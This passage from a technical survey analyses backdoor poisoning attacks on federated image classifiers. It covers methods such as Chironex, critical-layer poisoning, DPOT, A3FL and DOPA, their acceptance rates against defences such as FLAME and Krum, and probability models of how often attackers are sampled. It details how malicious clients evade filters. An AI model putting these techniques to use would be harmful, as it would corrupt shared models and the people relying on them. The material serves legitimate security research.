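where $w$ is the weight of the connection and $\gamma$ is a threshold. The attacker counts how often each neuron passes this test on clean images in the global model. It then briefly trains a backdoored copy and repeats the count on images with the trigger. Neurons that pass much more often in the second count form the set $B$ of backdoor neurons. For the early, convolutional layers, the attacker simply takes the most active neurons.

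The final round of training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + L_{\text{bd}} + \alpha \sum_{i \in B}(|w_i| + |b_i|) + \beta\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{clean}}\|$$

The first two terms are the errors on clean and triggered images. The third pushes the weights $w_i$ and biases $b_i$ of the backdoor neurons towards zero. The last term pulls the malicious model $\theta$ towards $\theta_{\text{clean}}$, a model that the attacker trains on its own clean data as an honest client would.

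Qiao and colleagues tested the Chironex attack with 1,000 clients, ten of them malicious. The server sampled ten clients at random each round, so at least one malicious client should appear in about one round in ten. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Chironex's attack success rate against the FLAME defense was 97.6%. FLAME accepted about 80% of the malicious updates on that set and on handwritten digits, and nearly 60% on CIFAR-10. These rates were roughly four to eight times those of the other attacks tested, including Neurotoxin. FLAME also rejected around 40% of honest updates under Chironex, compared with fewer than 10% under the other attacks.

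With only one malicious client, the attack's success rate fell below 50%. The server would sample that client an average of twice in the experiment's 200 rounds.

In a test under FLAME, Chironex's success rate fell to about 20% when Qiao and colleagues removed the neuron penalty, and to zero when they removed the distance penalty instead. Much of the stealth therefore comes from keeping the whole model close to an honest one, an idea that goes back to constrain-and-scale. They argue that Neurotoxin makes updates noticeably less similar to honest ones, but they did not design Chironex to last after the attacker leaves.

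### Poisoning only the layers that the backdoor needs

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, work with whole layers. They found that a backdoor often depends on only a few of them, which they call backdoor-critical. The attacker finds these layers by exchanging parts between two models:

1. It trains the global model on clean data to get an honest model, then trains a copy of that on poisoned data to get a malicious one.
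2. It replaces one layer of the malicious model with the honest version, measures how far attack success falls, puts the layer back and moves on to the next. It then ranks the layers by the size of the fall.
3. It copies layers from the malicious model into the honest one in that order, until the honest model's attack success comes close to the malicious model's.

Suppose the malicious model has a success rate of 95%. Replacing layers A, B, C and D one at a time lowers it to 94%, 93%, 12% and 60%, so the layers rank C, D, B, A by size of drop. Copying C into the honest model gives a success rate of 70%, and adding D raises it to 92%. If the attacker's target is 90%, the attacker stops there and treats C and D as the critical layers.

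In a five-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a single layer was enough for the backdoor. The change is not necessarily small, because this layer holds more than 98% of the network's weights, going by the dimensions listed in the paper. The idea that the backdoor takes up only a small part of the network makes more sense for the two larger networks in the study, ResNet-18 and VGG-19.

The attacker builds its submission from two sources. The critical layers come from the malicious model, and the rest come from $u_{\text{avg}}$, an average of honest models that the compromised clients train on their own clean data:

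$$\tilde{w} = v \circ u_{\text{mal}} + (1 - v) \circ u_{\text{avg}}$$

Here $v$ is 1 for a critical layer and 0 for any other, and $\circ$ applies $v$ layer by layer. The attacker also simulates the server's filter and drops layers from the set if the simulated filter rejects the update.

The tests used 100 clients, ten of which were malicious. Each round included ten clients, exactly one of them malicious. Clients held different mixes of data. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum and FLAME each accepted 93% of the malicious updates. When the attacker used ordinary training on triggered images instead, Multi-Krum accepted 3% and FLAME 6%. The average attack success rate was about 90% under both defences, compared with 4% under Multi-Krum and 7% under FLAME for the ordinary attack.

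Multi-Krum accepted 34% of honest updates in that experiment, so it accepted the attacker more often than honest clients. Averaging probably explains much of this. Suppose honest updates scatter independently around a common centre with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared distance between two of them is $2\sigma^2$, but between an average of ten and another honest update it is only $1.1\sigma^2$, so the average's Krum score would be a little over half the usual one. The poisoned layers raise the attacker's score, but from a much lower starting point. Without averaging and without the simulated filter, the acceptance rate was 52%.

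As a control, Zhuang and colleagues poisoned the same number of layers but chose them at random from the non-critical ones. FLAME still accepted 98.5% of the updates. However, the attack success rate fell from 84% with the critical layers to 3% on VGG-19, and from 90% to 46% on ResNet-18. Poisoning only a few layers got the updates accepted, but the attack's success depended largely on which layers were poisoned.

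Distance penalties on the whole model did worse. Multi-Krum rejected every update from these attacks, no matter how strong the penalty was. FLAME accepted more of the updates as the penalty increased, but attack success fell from 94% to 4%.

The layer attack failed completely on the five-layer network under the robust learning rate defence. Under this rule, clients' updates in effect vote on whether each weight should rise or fall, and the server moves the weight the opposite way if the majority is too small. Zhuang and colleagues responded by sending the mirror image of the malicious change,

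$$w_{\text{sent}} = w - (w_{\text{mal}} - w)$$

where $w_{\text{mal}}$ here stands for the honest model with the malicious layers inserted. The server's own reversal then restores the backdoor. This reached 66% on the small network but less than 1% on the larger ones, where the server mostly didn't reverse the relevant weights. The unmirrored attack already worked there.

### Later versions of the layer approach

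Yang, Yan and colleagues, in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment*, a 2025 conference paper, argue that poisoning only the critical layers throws away useful parts of the backdoor. Their attack changes every layer but limits the length of each change separately. After each pass through its data, the attacker multiplies its change in layer $l$ by

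$$S_l = \min\left(1, \frac{\|\Delta w_{g,l}\|}{\|\Delta w_{m,l}\|}\right)$$

where $\Delta w_{g,l}$ is the previous global update in that layer and $\Delta w_{m,l}$ is the attacker's current change. This is projected gradient descent with a separate limit for each layer, which the attacker reads off the global model's own recent movement.

For example, suppose the attacker's changes in two layers have lengths 4 and 0.3, and the previous global update had lengths 1 and 0.3. A single limit on the whole model would multiply both changes by about 0.26, shrinking the second to 0.08 even though it was already an ordinary size. Separate limits for each layer would reduce the first to 1 and leave the second unchanged. Honest updates partly cancel when averaged, so these limits are usually lower than the length of a typical honest update.

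The experiments again used a 10% attacker share, with one attacker in every round. With VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, FLAME accepted 90% of malicious updates under both kinds of limit, but average attack success was 46% with one limit for the whole model and 97% with separate limits. Separate limits made the attack stronger but not stealthier. Multi-Krum accepted slightly fewer of these updates than of updates from the critical-layers attack. All the attacks compared were weaker when attackers took part less often.

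In *POLAR*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also target critical layers, but they criticise Zhuang and colleagues' method of testing layers one at a time because it ignores how layers work together. They also found that its selection shifted from round to round and sometimes included too many layers. POLAR instead tries random combinations of layers and uses reinforcement learning to make successful ones more likely, with a penalty on the number of layers. With fewer than 10% of clients malicious, POLAR's average success rate on ResNet-18 was 74% against FLARE, a defence that compares models' internal representations, while Zhuang and colleagues' method reached 60%. Without a defence, both reached about 90%.

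A layer from the malicious model may also work badly next to honest layers, because it was trained on inputs from other malicious layers. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, February 2026) addresses this weakness with the Layer Smoothing Attack. The attacker inserts the critical layers into the honest model, freezes everything else, and trains the inserted layers a little longer on poisoned data so that they adapt to the layers around them. The attacker then fills in the remaining layers from an average of honest models, as before.

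With a 10% attacker share, FLAME accepted 89.5% to 97% of these updates, depending on the network. Attack success under FLAME was 97% on ResNet-18 and 93% on VGG-19, but only 66% on the five-layer network. Compared with the critical-layers attack on VGG-19, smoothing raised the acceptance rate from 65.5% to 97% but raised attack success by only half a percentage point.

The table compares results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under FLAME, all with a 10% attacker share:

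| Attack | Tested by | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates accepted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger training | Zhuang and colleagues | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Critical layers | Zhuang and colleagues | 93% | 59% | 90% |
| Critical layers | Yang and colleagues | 90% | 65% | 90% |
| Critical layers | Foroughi and colleagues | 57% | 64% | 82% |
| Layer-wise alignment | Yang and colleagues | 88% | 64% | 98% |
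| Layer smoothing | Foroughi and colleagues | 89.5% | 59% | 97% |

Foroughi and colleagues report a much lower acceptance rate for the critical-layers attack than the other two papers do, which makes their own attack look better. They also label their success rates as best-run results, but their figures for two older attacks are identical to the averages that Zhuang and colleagues had published, so the comparison mixes best runs with averages. All three papers show a large gap between the layer attacks and ordinary trigger training, but differences of a few points among the layer attacks mean little.

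### Quiet weights or critical layers

These methods put the backdoor in different places. Neurotoxin and the sign-flipping attack use weights that matter little to honest training. The critical-layers attack uses the layers where the backdoor works best, even if honest clients also change those layers a lot. Chironex moves the backdoor away from the neurons that contribute most to it, which is nearly the opposite of the critical-layers approach.

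Part of the disagreement comes from their different goals. An attacker who will soon leave needs weights that nobody else changes. An attacker who takes part in every round can restore the backdoor each time, so getting past the filter matters more than making the backdoor last. Zhuang and colleagues tested the second situation, and their results don't show that a backdoor in critical layers would last long after an attack ends. Neurotoxin's backdoors are long-lived, but that doesn't show that it can pass a filter such as FLAME.

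The ideas also apply at different scales, since a critical layer may contain hundreds of thousands of weights, most of which honest clients barely change in a given round. Yu and colleagues report that the SDBA attack combines layer selection with masked gradients.

### What selective changes cost the attacker

Using fewer weights makes the backdoor harder to learn. Zhang and colleagues found that Neurotoxin takes longer than the unmasked attack to plant a backdoor, which is a drawback if the server rarely samples the attacker. Attacks limited to certain layers also succeed less often. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, Yang and colleagues measured an average success rate without any defence of 62% for the critical-layers attack and nearly 100% for ordinary trigger training. Layer-wise alignment, which uses every layer, reached 97%.

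The attacker's information also becomes outdated. Neurotoxin, sign-flipping and layer-wise alignment all need the latest change in the global model, so the attacker must have the model from two consecutive rounds. A client normally receives the model only when the server samples it. If the server samples ten of 1,000 clients per round, one client waits 100 rounds on average, and a group of ten that share what they receive waits about ten. Zhuang, Yu, Foroughi and their colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the attacker sees the global model in every round.

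Fang and Chen do address gaps between the rounds a malicious client joins. The client saves the last model it received and compares it with the next one, so the difference covers all the rounds in between. This difference may still reveal which weights honest training uses, although it misses any that changed and then returned to their earlier values. It is a less reliable guide to the length of an honest update, because the model can move much further in ten rounds than in one. An attacker who matched that length in a single update could easily exceed what honest clients send.

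Critical layers also change during training. When Zhuang and colleagues kept using the layers found in the first round, the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 with no defence fell to 38%, compared with about 95% when the attacker repeated the search every round. Foroughi and colleagues saw little loss when they repeated the search at fixed intervals, so an occasional search may be enough, although an attacker who is rarely sampled can't freely choose those intervals.

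Finally, an attack that changes only a few weights can still be detected if it changes them a lot. Zhuang and colleagues tested an earlier attack that replaces a narrow path through the network, about 3% of its weights. It succeeded more than 96% of the time under plain averaging but less than 5% of the time under the defenses Multi-Krum and FLAME, because the replaced weights changed so much.

Defences can look for such concentration directly. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, have the server measure, layer by layer, how much the clients' updates disagree in direction. For $N$ clients, the score of layer $l$ is the average cosine distance over all pairs:

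$$d_l = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(\Delta_{i,l}, \Delta_{j,l})\right)$$

The server then groups clients using only the layers with the highest scores, so that millions of unaffected weights don't hide the few that carry the backdoor. After a second check for honest clients it wrongly flagged and malicious ones it missed, it replaces the suspicious layers of each rejected update with those of a similar honest client. Abacha and colleagues report that the attack success rate stayed below 2.1% in all their main tests, including those with Neurotoxin, and that the defense wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of honest clients.

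FedSurrogate was not tested against the layer attacks, which are its obvious challenge. Zhuang and colleagues had earlier reported attack success rates of at least 52% against a different defence that adapts to individual layers, so examining layers separately is not always enough. FedSurrogate also requires most clients to be honest and cannot run under ordinary secure aggregation.

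## Fitting the trigger to the model

The attacks described so far start with a trigger and change the model until the trigger produces the output the attacker wants. An attacker can also leave the model alone and search for a pattern that already nearly produces that output. Fang and Chen's sign-flipping attack did some of this, and other attacks rely mainly on the search.

### Why a fitted trigger needs a smaller update

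Ordinary backdoor training holds the trigger fixed and adjusts the weights. Trigger optimisation holds the weights $w$ fixed and adjusts the trigger $\delta$:

$$\min_\delta \ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} L\big(f_w(x \oplus \delta),\, y_t\big)$$

Here $f_w(x \oplus \delta)$ is the global model's output for image $x$ with the trigger added, $y_t$ is the attacker's label, and $D$ is a set of the attacker's images. The loss $L$ measures how far this output is from $y_t$. The attacker calculates how brightening or darkening each trigger pixel would change the loss, adjusts the pixels to reduce the loss, and repeats. The malicious client then trains on a mixture of ordinary images and images with the finished trigger.

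Training changes weights more when the model's error is larger, so a trigger that the model nearly obeys causes little change. Zhang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning*, show this for a linear model with weights $\beta$ and squared error. A triggered image $x_t$ contributes the gradient

$$g_{\text{bd}} = 2\,x_t^{\top}(x_t\beta - y_t)$$

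which shrinks to zero as the output $x_t\beta$ approaches the target $y_t$. What remains of the client's update comes from its ordinary images.

Suppose a model has two weights, 0.2 and 0.8, one for each pixel of a two-pixel image. The clean image (1, 0) gives an output of 0.2, and the correct answer is 0. With a step size of 1, training on this image changes the weights by (−0.4, 0), which is the honest change. The attacker wants an output of 1 whenever the second pixel lights up. With a fixed trigger of brightness 0.25, the output is 0.4, and training towards 1 changes the weights by (+1.2, +0.3). Averaging the two changes gives (+0.4, +0.15), which has a cosine similarity of −0.94 to the honest change. With a trigger of brightness 1, the output is already 1, so training on the triggered image changes nothing. The average is then (−0.2, 0), which points in the same direction as the honest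 change but adds no backdoor, because the model already gives the attacker's output for that trigger.

The paper's attack, DPOT, fits a new trigger in every round. It selects the pixels that most influence the loss, whether or not they are adjacent, and then optimises their values. The malicious clients alter only their data and run the prescribed training, so secure hardware that prevented tampering with the training would not stop them. In the CIFAR-10 tests, two of 50 clients were malicious and every client took part in every round. Attack success reached 100% under plain averaging, the median and Krum. Under FLAME it reached 60%, compared with 19% for a fixed patch.

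### Keeping up with a changing model

A trigger fitted to the current global model may fail on the next one, because honest clients keep changing the weights. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) found in *A3FL* that earlier attacks reached nearly 100% success on the attacker's own local model but did much worse on the global model. The sign-flipping attack, for example, stayed below 20% success on the global model for the first few rounds.

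In A3FL, the attacker prepares for an unusually hostile change. It copies the global model and trains the copy to label triggered images correctly, as if the server had discovered the trigger and were trying to remove it. The trigger then has to work on both models:

$$\min_\delta \ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_w(x \oplus \delta), y_t) + \lambda\,L(f_{w'}(x \oplus \delta), y_t)\big]$$

where $w'$ are the weights of the retrained copy and $\lambda$ sets how much the copy counts. The attacker alternates between improving the trigger and retraining the copy against it.

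The main tests used CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, with ten sampled at random in each of 100 attack rounds. A single malicious client, which the server would sample ten times on average, reached 99.75% success under norm clipping, compared with 13.9% for the best of four other attacks. The retrained copy contributed little to this result, since varying its weight, even down to zero, changed success under clipping by no more than half a percentage point. It mattered more after the attack. In a test with 20 malicious clients and plain averaging, success 1,000 rounds later was 85% with the copy and 69% without it.

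The fitted trigger did not make A3FL's updates harder to detect in every test. Krum accepted updates from the trigger-optimising attacks only twice in 100 rounds, less often than it accepted updates from fixed-trigger attacks. A3FL still outperformed the fixed-trigger attacks because its success rate rose quickly to 100% once Krum accepted an update.

Other researchers have obtained weaker results with A3FL. Zhang, Gong and Reiter tested its triggers from the first round of training, using poisoned data alone. Under plain averaging, the triggers succeeded 49% of the time, much less often than a fixed patch. Dao and colleagues also found an error in A3FL's published code, and correcting it made the attack much weaker.

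Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, in *IBA*, another 2023 paper, replace the patch with faint noise across the whole image. A second neural network, the generator $G$, produces different noise for each image:

$$T(x) = x + G(x), \qquad \|G(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The condition means that no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. At first, the malicious client sends honest updates while it trains the generator against its own honestly trained model. It starts poisoning only when the noise fools that model 85% of the time. It then gradually lowers $\epsilon$ and occasionally retrains the generator to keep up with the global model. It can also use PGD to keep its updates small and, like Neurotoxin, avoid the weights that honest training changes most.

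With one attacker taking part every ten rounds, IBA reached 87% success on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging. Under Krum, the basic attack reached 27%, rising to 50% with PGD and 66% with both PGD and model replacement, so the attack still depended on how the attacker shaped the update. The noise is also limited in practice because the attacker has to run every image through the generator first, which is easier with an uploaded file than with an object in front of a camera.

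### One client with about five appearances

*DOPA* (2025) prepares the trigger for several possible changes to the model. The attacker makes several copies of the global model and briefly trains each on a different part of its own data, at a different learning rate. The copies simulate different ways honest clients might change the model. The attacker then looks for a trigger with a low average loss across the copies.

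At each step, copy $k$ gives a gradient $g_k$, the change to the trigger that would affect that copy most. The attack measures how well the $K$ gradients agree:

$$C = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_j)\big)$$

If three copies have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, the negative one counts as zero and $C$ is 0.4. The attacker takes a larger step when $C$ is higher. But all the copies learn from one client's data, so they can't imitate training on kinds of data that this client lacks.

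In the tests, one of 100 clients was malicious and the server sampled ten clients at random per round. The attack lasted 50 rounds and started from a clean, trained model, so the server would sample the attacker five times on average. The paper reports 70–100% success "in most scenarios", and how often this holds depends on the dataset and the network:

| Setting | Defences with at least 70% success | Exceptions |
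|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, mildly uneven data | 10 of 12 | Krum 43%, FLTrust 46% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, very uneven data | 10 of 12 | Krum 47%, FLTrust 38% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, mildly uneven data | 12 of 12 | None |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18, mildly uneven data | 7 of 12 | Krum 1%, FLAME 2%, median 20%, median-anchored clipping 51%, trimmed mean 54% |

FLTrust compares each update's direction with that of an update the server computes from its own clean data. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging.

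With the same single client and mildly uneven data, Neurotoxin's success rate was below 1% under plain averaging, while A3FL's was 99%. When the data were very uneven, A3FL's rate fell to 17% and DOPA's stayed at 100%. All the experiments used one random seed, so they don't show how much the results depend on when the server samples the attacker.

### Backdoor or adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input altered to fool an unpoisoned model. Researchers find such inputs by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels, and trigger optimisation works the same way. A single pattern that fools a model on most images is called a universal adversarial perturbation. An optimised trigger can therefore succeed because the attacker planted a backdoor, because the model was already vulnerable to that pattern, or both. This ambiguity is much less likely with an arbitrary fixed patch,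 since nobody has searched for one that fools an unpoisoned model.

Researchers can separate the two effects by testing the same trigger on a second model trained from the same starting point, with the same honest clients and number of rounds but no malicious updates. If the trigger succeeds 95% of the time on the attacked model and 55% on the clean one, the poisoning accounts for the difference of 40 percentage points.

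Zhang, Gong and Reiter came closest to this test. They repeated the training with only honest clients, fitted a trigger to the global model in each round and tried it on the next round's model. Final success is the average over the last five rounds, and average success covers the whole run. On CIFAR-10 they found:

| Server's rule | Final success, all clients honest | Final success, two malicious clients | Average success, all clients honest | Average success, two malicious clients |
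|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 56% | 100% | 51% | 99% |
| Median | 57% | 100% | 49% | 96% |
| Krum | 21% | 100% | 24% | 90% |
| FLAIR | 54% | 62% | 46% | 51% |
| FLAME | 28% | 60% | 51% | 56% |

FLAIR gives less weight to clients whose updates disagree in sign with the previous global update.

An attack counts as effective in the paper if its final success rate exceeds 50%. On CIFAR-10, the trigger alone achieved this under five of the nine rules tested, with no malicious clients. Malicious updates clearly raised success under plain averaging, the median and Krum. Under FLAIR and FLAME they added only about five points to average success, so these defences may have kept out most of the backdoor even though the attack appeared to succeed. The comparison isn't exact, because the run without malicious clients used newly fitted triggers instead of those from the attacked run.

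*DOPA* reports a different control in its appendix, in which a saved CIFAR-10 trigger succeeded 50.4% of the time on a separately trained model that had never received a malicious update. In some runs, Krum rejected every malicious update and success still reached 40–50%. The 43% and 47% reported under Krum are therefore weak evidence that any backdoor got through. The saved trigger had scored only 46% while the attacker was optimising it, so the test doesn't show how well the triggers that reached 100% under other defences would work on a clean model. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 1% success under Krum suggests that the trigger does little by itself, so most of the 78% under plain averaging probably comes from a planted backdoor.

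For IBA, Nguyen and colleagues report success rates without an attack of 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on Tiny ImageNet, about what guessing would give. Their table doesn't specify which trigger produced these figures. A fully trained generator should do better, since it has to fool an honest local model 85% of the time before poisoning starts, although with stronger noise than the final attack uses. Dao and colleagues measured success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before poisoning began.

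Zhang, Jia and colleagues report no such control for A3FL, but the comparison in *DOPA* gives indirect evidence. With one malicious client and mildly uneven data, A3FL reached 99% under plain averaging but only 11% under Krum and 8% under FLAME, close to the 10% expected from guessing. If those two defences kept the malicious updates out, A3FL's trigger did little by itself, and most of the 99% came from changes to the model's weights.

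### What depends on being sampled

The part of the attack's success that comes from the trigger alone requires no malicious update, so it remains even if the server never samples the attacker. But the attacker needs a fairly recent copy of the model to fit the trigger to. Zhang, Gong and Reiter assume that clients can read the global model in every round, and anyone with a deployed model on their device may be able to read that version. The part that comes from changes to the model's weights requires accepted malicious updates, so it depends on how often the server samples a malicious client.

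High success after a few appearances could therefore mean that the attacker planted the backdoor efficiently, or that the trigger worked with little change to the weights. On CIFAR-10, DOPA's success rate may have started at around 50%, while that of Neurotoxin's fixed trigger started near zero, so their final rates after about five appearances don't show which one plants a backdoor better. The DPOT experiments include a control, but every client takes part in every round. The DOPA experiments test rare participation but lack a matched control for the triggers that reached 100%.

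Measurements of a backdoor's lifespan are open to the same confusion. An optimised trigger can exploit a weakness that honest training produced, and further honest training won't necessarily remove that weakness, so the trigger can keep working long after the attacker leaves. The clean model in DOPA's control test scored 50.4%, so it would count as having a live backdoor under the usual 50% threshold.

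## What probability and theory predict when attackers are rarely sampled

Unless the trigger works by itself, the attacker needs the server to sample a malicious client. We can calculate how often that happens with simple probability. It is harder to predict whether rare appearances are enough to create a backdoor, because honest clients keep training the model in between.

### How often an attacker appears

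Suppose the server samples $m$ of $N$ clients at random and the attacker controls $K$ of them. As Sun and colleagues note, the number of malicious clients in a round, $X$, then follows a hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back:

$$P(X = j) = \frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{m-j}}{\binom{N}{m}}, \qquad E[X] = \frac{mK}{N}$$

With 100 clients, 5 of them malicious, and 10 sampled per round, the mean number of attackers per round is 0.5. The chance of no attacker is 58%, of exactly one 34%, and of two or more 8%. The attack frequency, meaning the share of rounds with at least one attacker, is therefore 42%. It is a little below the mean because some rounds contain several attackers.

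Suppose the server in a phone network samples 1,000 of ten million devices each round and the attacker controls 100. The server then picks an average of 0.01 attacker devices per round, so at least one of them appears in about one round in 100. An attacker with a single device would wait 10,000 rounds on average to be sampled. To appear in half of all rounds, the attacker would need about 6,900 devices, only 0.07% of the total.

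How rare the attacks are therefore depends on both the attackers' share of clients and the number of clients sampled per round. If 1% of clients are attackers, a server that samples ten clients per round will pick an attacker in about one round in ten, while a server that samples 1,000 will pick about ten attackers every round.

Random sampling also makes the gaps between attacker appearances uneven. If each round has a 1% chance of including an attacker, there is a 37% chance that none appears in the first 100 rounds, and about one gap in ten lasts longer than 230 rounds. A fixed-frequency schedule with one attacker every 100 rounds has nearly the same average frequency but no long gaps or clusters.

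### Why sampling more clients does not dilute the attackers

If all sampled clients have equal weight, malicious clients make up $X/m$ of the average in a given round. The expected value of this share is

$$\frac{E[X]}{m} = \frac{K}{N}$$

and the number sampled cancels out. With 5 malicious clients in 100, the expected share is 5% whether the server samples 10 clients or 50. With 10, an attacker is present in 42% of rounds and the attackers' share in those rounds averages 12%. With 50, an attacker is present in 97% of rounds, with an average share of 5.1%. Sampling more clients makes appearances more common and each one weaker.

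This balance assumes that malicious updates are of ordinary size. In model replacement, the attacker scales up its update to cancel the averaging, so the update has its full effect however many clients the server samples. Sampling more clients only gives the attacker more opportunities to take part. Norm clipping restores the balance by limiting the size of each update, so that one update can move the model less as the server samples more clients.

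### A simple model of planting and forgetting

The expected share doesn't show whether the effects of separate appearances accumulate. The following model is only an illustration and doesn't come from a published study. Let $b$ be the strength of the backdoor, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully planted). Each appearance closes a fraction $g$ of the remaining distance to 1, and each round without an attacker multiplies the strength by $r$:

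$$b \to b + g(1-b) \quad \text{(attacker present)}, \qquad b \to r\,b \quad \text{(attacker absent)}$$

Suppose one attacker takes part every $f$ rounds. After enough cycles, the strength just after each appearance settles at a peak $P$. Over the next $f-1$ rounds it falls to $r^{f-1}P$, and the next appearance has to bring it back to $P$:

$$P = r^{f-1}P + g\,(1 - r^{f-1}P) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{g}{1-(1-g)\,r^{f-1}}$$

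| Gain per appearance, $g$ | Share kept per honest round, $r$ | Peak, every round | Peak, one round in 10 | Peak, one round in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

In the first row, an attacker who appears once in 100 rounds never gets beyond the effect of a single appearance, because the backdoor vanishes before the next one. If the backdoor fades about a tenth as fast, as in the second row, the same attacker does about as well as one who appears ten times as often in the first row. Slower forgetting can therefore substitute for frequent participation, so attacks designed to last, such as Neurotoxin, matter most to an attacker who is rarely sampled. Clipping lowers the other parameter, $g$, as in the third row.

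In this model, if $r$ is below 1, the backdoor's peak strength has a ceiling that depends on $f$, and waiting longer doesn't raise it. If $r$ is exactly 1, honest training never weakens the backdoor, and it eventually reaches full strength on any schedule. With $g = 0.3$, its strength then passes 0.9 at the attacker's seventh appearance, which is round 601 if the attacker appears every 100 rounds starting in round 1. The infrequent attackers of Wang and colleagues could therefore succeed in this model only if $r$ were very close to 1, which is plausible for edge-case backdoors, or if the backdoor worked at low strength.

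A filter that rejects some malicious updates lengthens the average gap between those that get through. If it accepts half of them, an attacker sampled once in 50 rounds gets an update through about once in 100.

The model has serious limits. Attack success need not rise in proportion to $b$, since the trigger may have no effect until the weights pass some threshold and then work almost every time. The model treats $g$ and $r$ as constants, but they change with the trigger, the learning rate, the honest clients' data and how close training is to convergence. It also leaves out the honest clients who train in the same round as the attacker, so it predicts full strength whenever an attacker takes part in every round. Sun and colleagues, however, stopped such an attack with a tight clipping bound.

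### What averaging over rounds hides

Lachnit and Karame analyse federated learning as a contest between two groups. They treat all honest clients as one learner with loss $F_b$ and all malicious clients as another with loss $F_m$, where a low $F_m$ means that the backdoor works. If the attacker share is $a$, the honest learning rate is $\eta_b$ and the malicious rate is $c$ times as high, the global model $\theta$ changes in each round by

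$$\theta^{t} = \theta^{t-1} - (1-a)\,\eta_b \nabla F_b(\theta^{t-1}) - a\,c\,\eta_b \nabla F_m(\theta^{t-1})$$

If the two gradients have equal length and point in opposite directions, the malicious group outweighs the honest one when $ac > 1-a$. With a 10% share, the malicious group needs a learning rate more than nine times the honest one, and with 5%, more than 19 times.

Lachnit and Karame simulated a tiny network that classifies points in a square, with a backdoor that changes the label in one region. Raising the honest learning rate $\eta_b$ increased the malicious loss, averaged over 200 rounds. The loss also levelled off as $c$ varied, which suggests that a well-chosen honest rate can limit the attack whatever rate the attacker uses. They give two reasons why higher honest rates help: larger honest updates have more influence, and high learning rates help a model generalise. The first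 reason cannot explain the effect when $c$ is fixed, because raising $\eta_b$ then enlarges both groups' steps in the same proportion. Their experiments with full attacks agree with the simulation.

In this analysis, the total number of clients and the number sampled have "no direct impact" on the malicious loss, because the equation has the malicious group contribute a share $a$ in every round. Under random sampling, the group contributes nothing in some rounds and more than $a$ in others, so the equation captures its average contribution but leaves out the rounds in which no attacker is sampled.

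In the forgetting model with $g = 0.3$, $r = 0.9$ and one appearance in 100 rounds, the backdoor's strength jumps to 0.30 after each appearance and takes about 22 rounds to fall to 0.03, which is roughly its average. If the backdoor works at any strength above 0.2, it works in four rounds out of 100, but an analysis based on the average would show it as always too weak to work. Those four rounds matter if the operator releases the model from one of them.

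The averaging is less of a problem in the setting that Lachnit and Karame tested. With 10 malicious clients among 100 and 10 clients sampled per round, at least one attacker appears in 67% of rounds, so the gaps between appearances are short. The analysis does not carry over to an attacker who appears in 1% of rounds.

### Proven limits on a backdoor's influence

Some theorems do follow an attack through later honest rounds. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, study a server that clips the global model's weights to length $\rho$ in every round and then adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each weight. Malicious clients attack together in one round, $t_0$, and train honestly afterwards. The theorem compares the resulting model with the one that training would have produced without the attack. At round $T$, the statistical distance between them (the Kullback–Leibler divergence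 of their noisy versions) is at most

$$A \prod_{t=t_0+1}^{T} \left(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t) - 1\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor $A$ grows with the attackers' weight in the average, the scaling of their updates and the amount of poisoned data.

Each later round multiplies the bound by a factor below 1, similar to $r$ in the forgetting model. If $\rho/\sigma$ is 2, the factor is 0.954, and 99 honest rounds reduce the bound to 1% of its original value. If $\rho/\sigma$ is 3, 77% of the bound remains after the same number of rounds.

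The resemblance is limited, however, because the multiplier depends only on clipping and noise, so honest data that contradicts the backdoor doesn't make the bound shrink faster. Shrinking the bound by a useful amount also takes a lot of noise. A digit classifier with 784 pixels and ten classes has 7,840 weights, so at a ratio of 3 the noise vector would be about 30 times as long as the weight vector. In the paper's experiments, training for more rounds did not increase the largest backdoor the method could certify against, because the multiplier was practically 1.

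The proof also assumes a convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and the experiments use logistic regression. Every client takes part in every round. Xie and colleagues suggest applying the theorem repeatedly to cover an attacker who returns at a fixed frequency, but they give no bound for that case.

A second guarantee comes from differential privacy and does take client sampling into account. Training is private at the level of users, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if replacing one client's contribution changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small $\delta$. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, use this to limit what $k$ malicious clients can achieve. Let $J$ be the expected loss on the backdoor task, which is high when the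 backdoor fails. If $\delta$ is negligible, then

$$J_{\text{attacked}} \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J_{\text{clean}}$$

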